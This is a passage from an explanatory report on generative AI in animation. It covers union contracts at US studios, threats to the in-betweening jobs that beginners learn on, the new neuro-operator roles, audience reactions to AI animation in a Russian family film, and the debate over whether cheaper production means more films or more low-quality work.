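The guild is now using its right to consultation. In March 2026, its AI committee was preparing to meet Amazon and planning meetings with DreamWorks and Sony after hearing reports of AI use, according to The Animation Guild (2026). More artists are also coming under the contract. In August, DreamWorks' remote workers approved their first agreement, with 90 of the 108 eligible members voting and 97% of those voting in favour. Lang (2026) reported in *DreamWorks Remote Workers Ratify First TAG Contract, Securing Wage And Benefit Parity* that the lowest-paid artist's hourly pay will rise from $40.82 to $62.22. The raise also increases what a studio would save by eliminating the job.

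Voice actors have done somewhat better on AI. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, won its first AI protections for animation in 2024. A new four-year agreement expands those protections and raises pay by 3% a year (Lang, 2026, *AI Protections, Wage Hikes, Better Residuals*). Members had ratified it by 30 October (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

None of these contracts sets the number of films a studio must make, so they can't stop a studio from choosing the option in the first row of the table. They can still improve pay and conditions for the people in the third row.

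### How will beginners learn?

People have long entered drawn animation by doing in-betweens, clean-up and colouring. Hayao Miyazaki started as an in-betweener at the Japanese studio Toei in 1963. Beginners learn how a good animator spaces drawings by filling in the movement between them, and senior colleagues correct their mistakes. These tasks are also the easiest for Soyuzmultfilm to give to AI while keeping its promise to leave creative work to humans. The promise therefore protects today's directors and lead animators better than it protects beginners who might one day replace them.

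In-betweening also takes more judgment than its low rank in the trade suggests. Eric Bofa Nfon, the animation director of the feature *Tangles*, held each drawing for three or four frames instead of the usual two, and for eight in one scene. At eight, a second of film has only three drawings. He explained in Film Pro's *Живая кисть против алгоритмов* (2026) that the team couldn't just stretch the usual movement and had to decide which phases to draw. Someone who has drawn many in-betweens is better prepared to make that decision.

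Beginners could learn by correcting a model's drawings instead. They would see many more shots, including many bad ones, and might get to direct their own scenes sooner. But they would have to recognise weak movement before they had learned to animate well, so a studio that trained them this way would still need experienced animators with time to teach. The Otis researchers recommend new training routes that include AI from the start. They found that entry-level jobs were not yet disappearing on a large scale, though several interviewees feared they would.

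The Russian evidence is mostly about training and opinions, and little of it covers pay or vacancies. For *Роль медиа в создании образа цифрового художника в эпоху ИИ* (2026), Valeria Remeslo interviewed eight artists and compared their accounts with advertisements for seven online courses. The advertisements promised speed, a portfolio and demand for the student's skills, while the artists also spoke of pressure. Eight artists are too few to show how common this pressure is, but it resembles what the animators in California described.

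New jobs have also appeared. Yulia Lipatova, a co-founder of the Russian company Magic Studio, said that AI took over the main routine work, but that "neuro-operators", directors, writers and storyboard artists watched everything closely, according to Lenta.ru. A neuro-operator runs the models and chooses among the results. An in-betweener could learn to do this, but a company needs fewer operators than the in-betweeners they replace, because otherwise AI would save no labour.

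Russian animators don't have a public advocate comparable to the Animation Guild in this debate. Slashcheva chairs both the Animation Film Association and Soyuzmultfilm's board, so the association's statements are closer to an employer's view than a union's.

### Do viewers mind?

Some viewers mind AI animation when they notice it, but a good story can matter more to them. The best Russian evidence comes from *The Adventures of the Little Mammoth*, a family film that opened in October 2026 and is based on a Soviet cartoon. The research company Vanta Group surveyed its audience for Film Pro's *Зрители не любят заметную ИИ-анимацию*. The film reached its intended audience, with 58% choosing it because it suited the whole family and 34% because they knew the story from childhood. Yet 20% found it worse than expected, and its recommendation index was 27 points, which Vanta considered moderate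 for a family film.

Some of the less enthusiastic viewers blamed AI and unnatural movement, although the survey didn't list AI as an answer. One called the film cheap and ugly, and another liked the songs but found the AI creepy, especially at the end. The larger group of viewers, who enjoyed the film, praised its kindness and humour and said little about the pictures. Vanta didn't publish the number of people it surveyed or the share who complained about AI, so the survey can't show how much AI hurt the film.

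Mashkovtsev's belief that viewers don't think about how a film was made is therefore only partly right. Viewers did respond mainly to the film's values, and 45% named friendship as one of them. But bad animation made some viewers think about how it was made. A studio can avoid that reaction by fixing the pictures, but this takes time, so the last few weeks it cuts from the schedule may harm the film most.

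Some people object to AI even when they can't see signs of it in the picture, so better pictures won't satisfy everyone. In experiments with still pictures, people often rate the same image lower when it is labeled as made by AI. A studio that announces its use of AI in effect labels its film the same way. Children may not care, but parents usually buy the tickets, and they may react differently from the adults in these experiments.

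Objections can also be about jobs and consent. In May 2026, reactionary fan groups and animation communities drove an online backlash against Amazon's fund for AI-assisted shows, which they called a threat to human animators, according to Graphika's *Reactionary Fandoms Post Outrage at Amazon MGM Studios’ AI-Assisted Animation Program*. Loryn Brantz, who created a character for one of the shows, accused BuzzFeed of giving the character to an AI platform without involving her and called for a boycott of AI-produced animation, according to Gizmodo. People who post about animation care about it more than most viewers do, so their anger shows how a campaign can start but can't be used to estimate how many ticket sales a studio would lose.

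There is little direct evidence of how Russians feel about Soyuzmultfilm's own use of AI. The studio's quick correction of Slashcheva's remark in April suggests that its managers feared a bad reaction. The new film will be a better test, because viewers who have heard about the four-month production will look for mistakes.

### More directors or more rubbish?

Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks Animation, argues that cheaper production will lead to more films, bigger risks and new kinds of stories. In 2023 he predicted that AI could cut the time and cost of animation by as much as 90% within three years. Soyuzmultfilm cut its production time by 89%, though most comparable features have saved much less. Lang (2026) reports in *Jeffrey Katzenberg Says Artists Should Fight for AI Terms, Not Against AI* that Katzenberg compares AI to recorded sound, which put cinema musicians out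 of work but led to the musical and the modern film score.

His argument is strongest for people who could never have raised the money for a feature. A director who needs ten colleagues instead of 90 has to persuade far fewer investors. Soyuzmultfilm's family contest, which offered a first prize of a million roubles, was based on the same hope. When announcing it, AAKR claimed that such projects give talented creators access to the most advanced tools.

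Lang objects that Katzenberg explains little about how these gains would become work for the artists who lose their jobs. Katzenberg concedes that the musicians' jobs never came back. His investment firm has backed a company that develops AI animation tools, so he stands to gain if studios follow his advice. Sergei Ryabov, head of the Russian company AI Lab, thinks generative films should come from people who already know how to make films. He considers the models best suited to trailers, promotional clips and vertical series, because long dialogue scenes and emotions are harder.

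Critics fear that speed will lower standards. A motion creative director in the Otis study remembered another creative director saying that at some point the work was "good enough", and called this the biggest danger of AI. One reply is that producers accepted cheap animation long before AI, and that a studio can choose to use the saved time for more corrections. But a manager who has promised a four-month schedule has less room to ask for another month.

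Faster production could also fill the market with poor work. *AI 'slop' is flooding YouTube Kids* (Gioino, 2026) reports that more than 200 organisations and experts called on YouTube in April 2026 to deal with AI-generated "slop" aimed at children. Poor work is less likely to fill cinemas because someone has to select each film, and Soyuzmultfilm would risk its reputation by releasing it. But the studio's AI-made Cheburashka videos compete for children's attention online, where nobody has to select each video.

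A crowded market favours characters that parents already know. That helps Soyuzmultfilm, which has Cheburashka and the wolf and hare of *Nu, pogodi!*. To a lesser extent, it also helps Ivanova's books, which already have readers. A new director with an unknown story could make a film more cheaply than before but have more trouble finding an audience.
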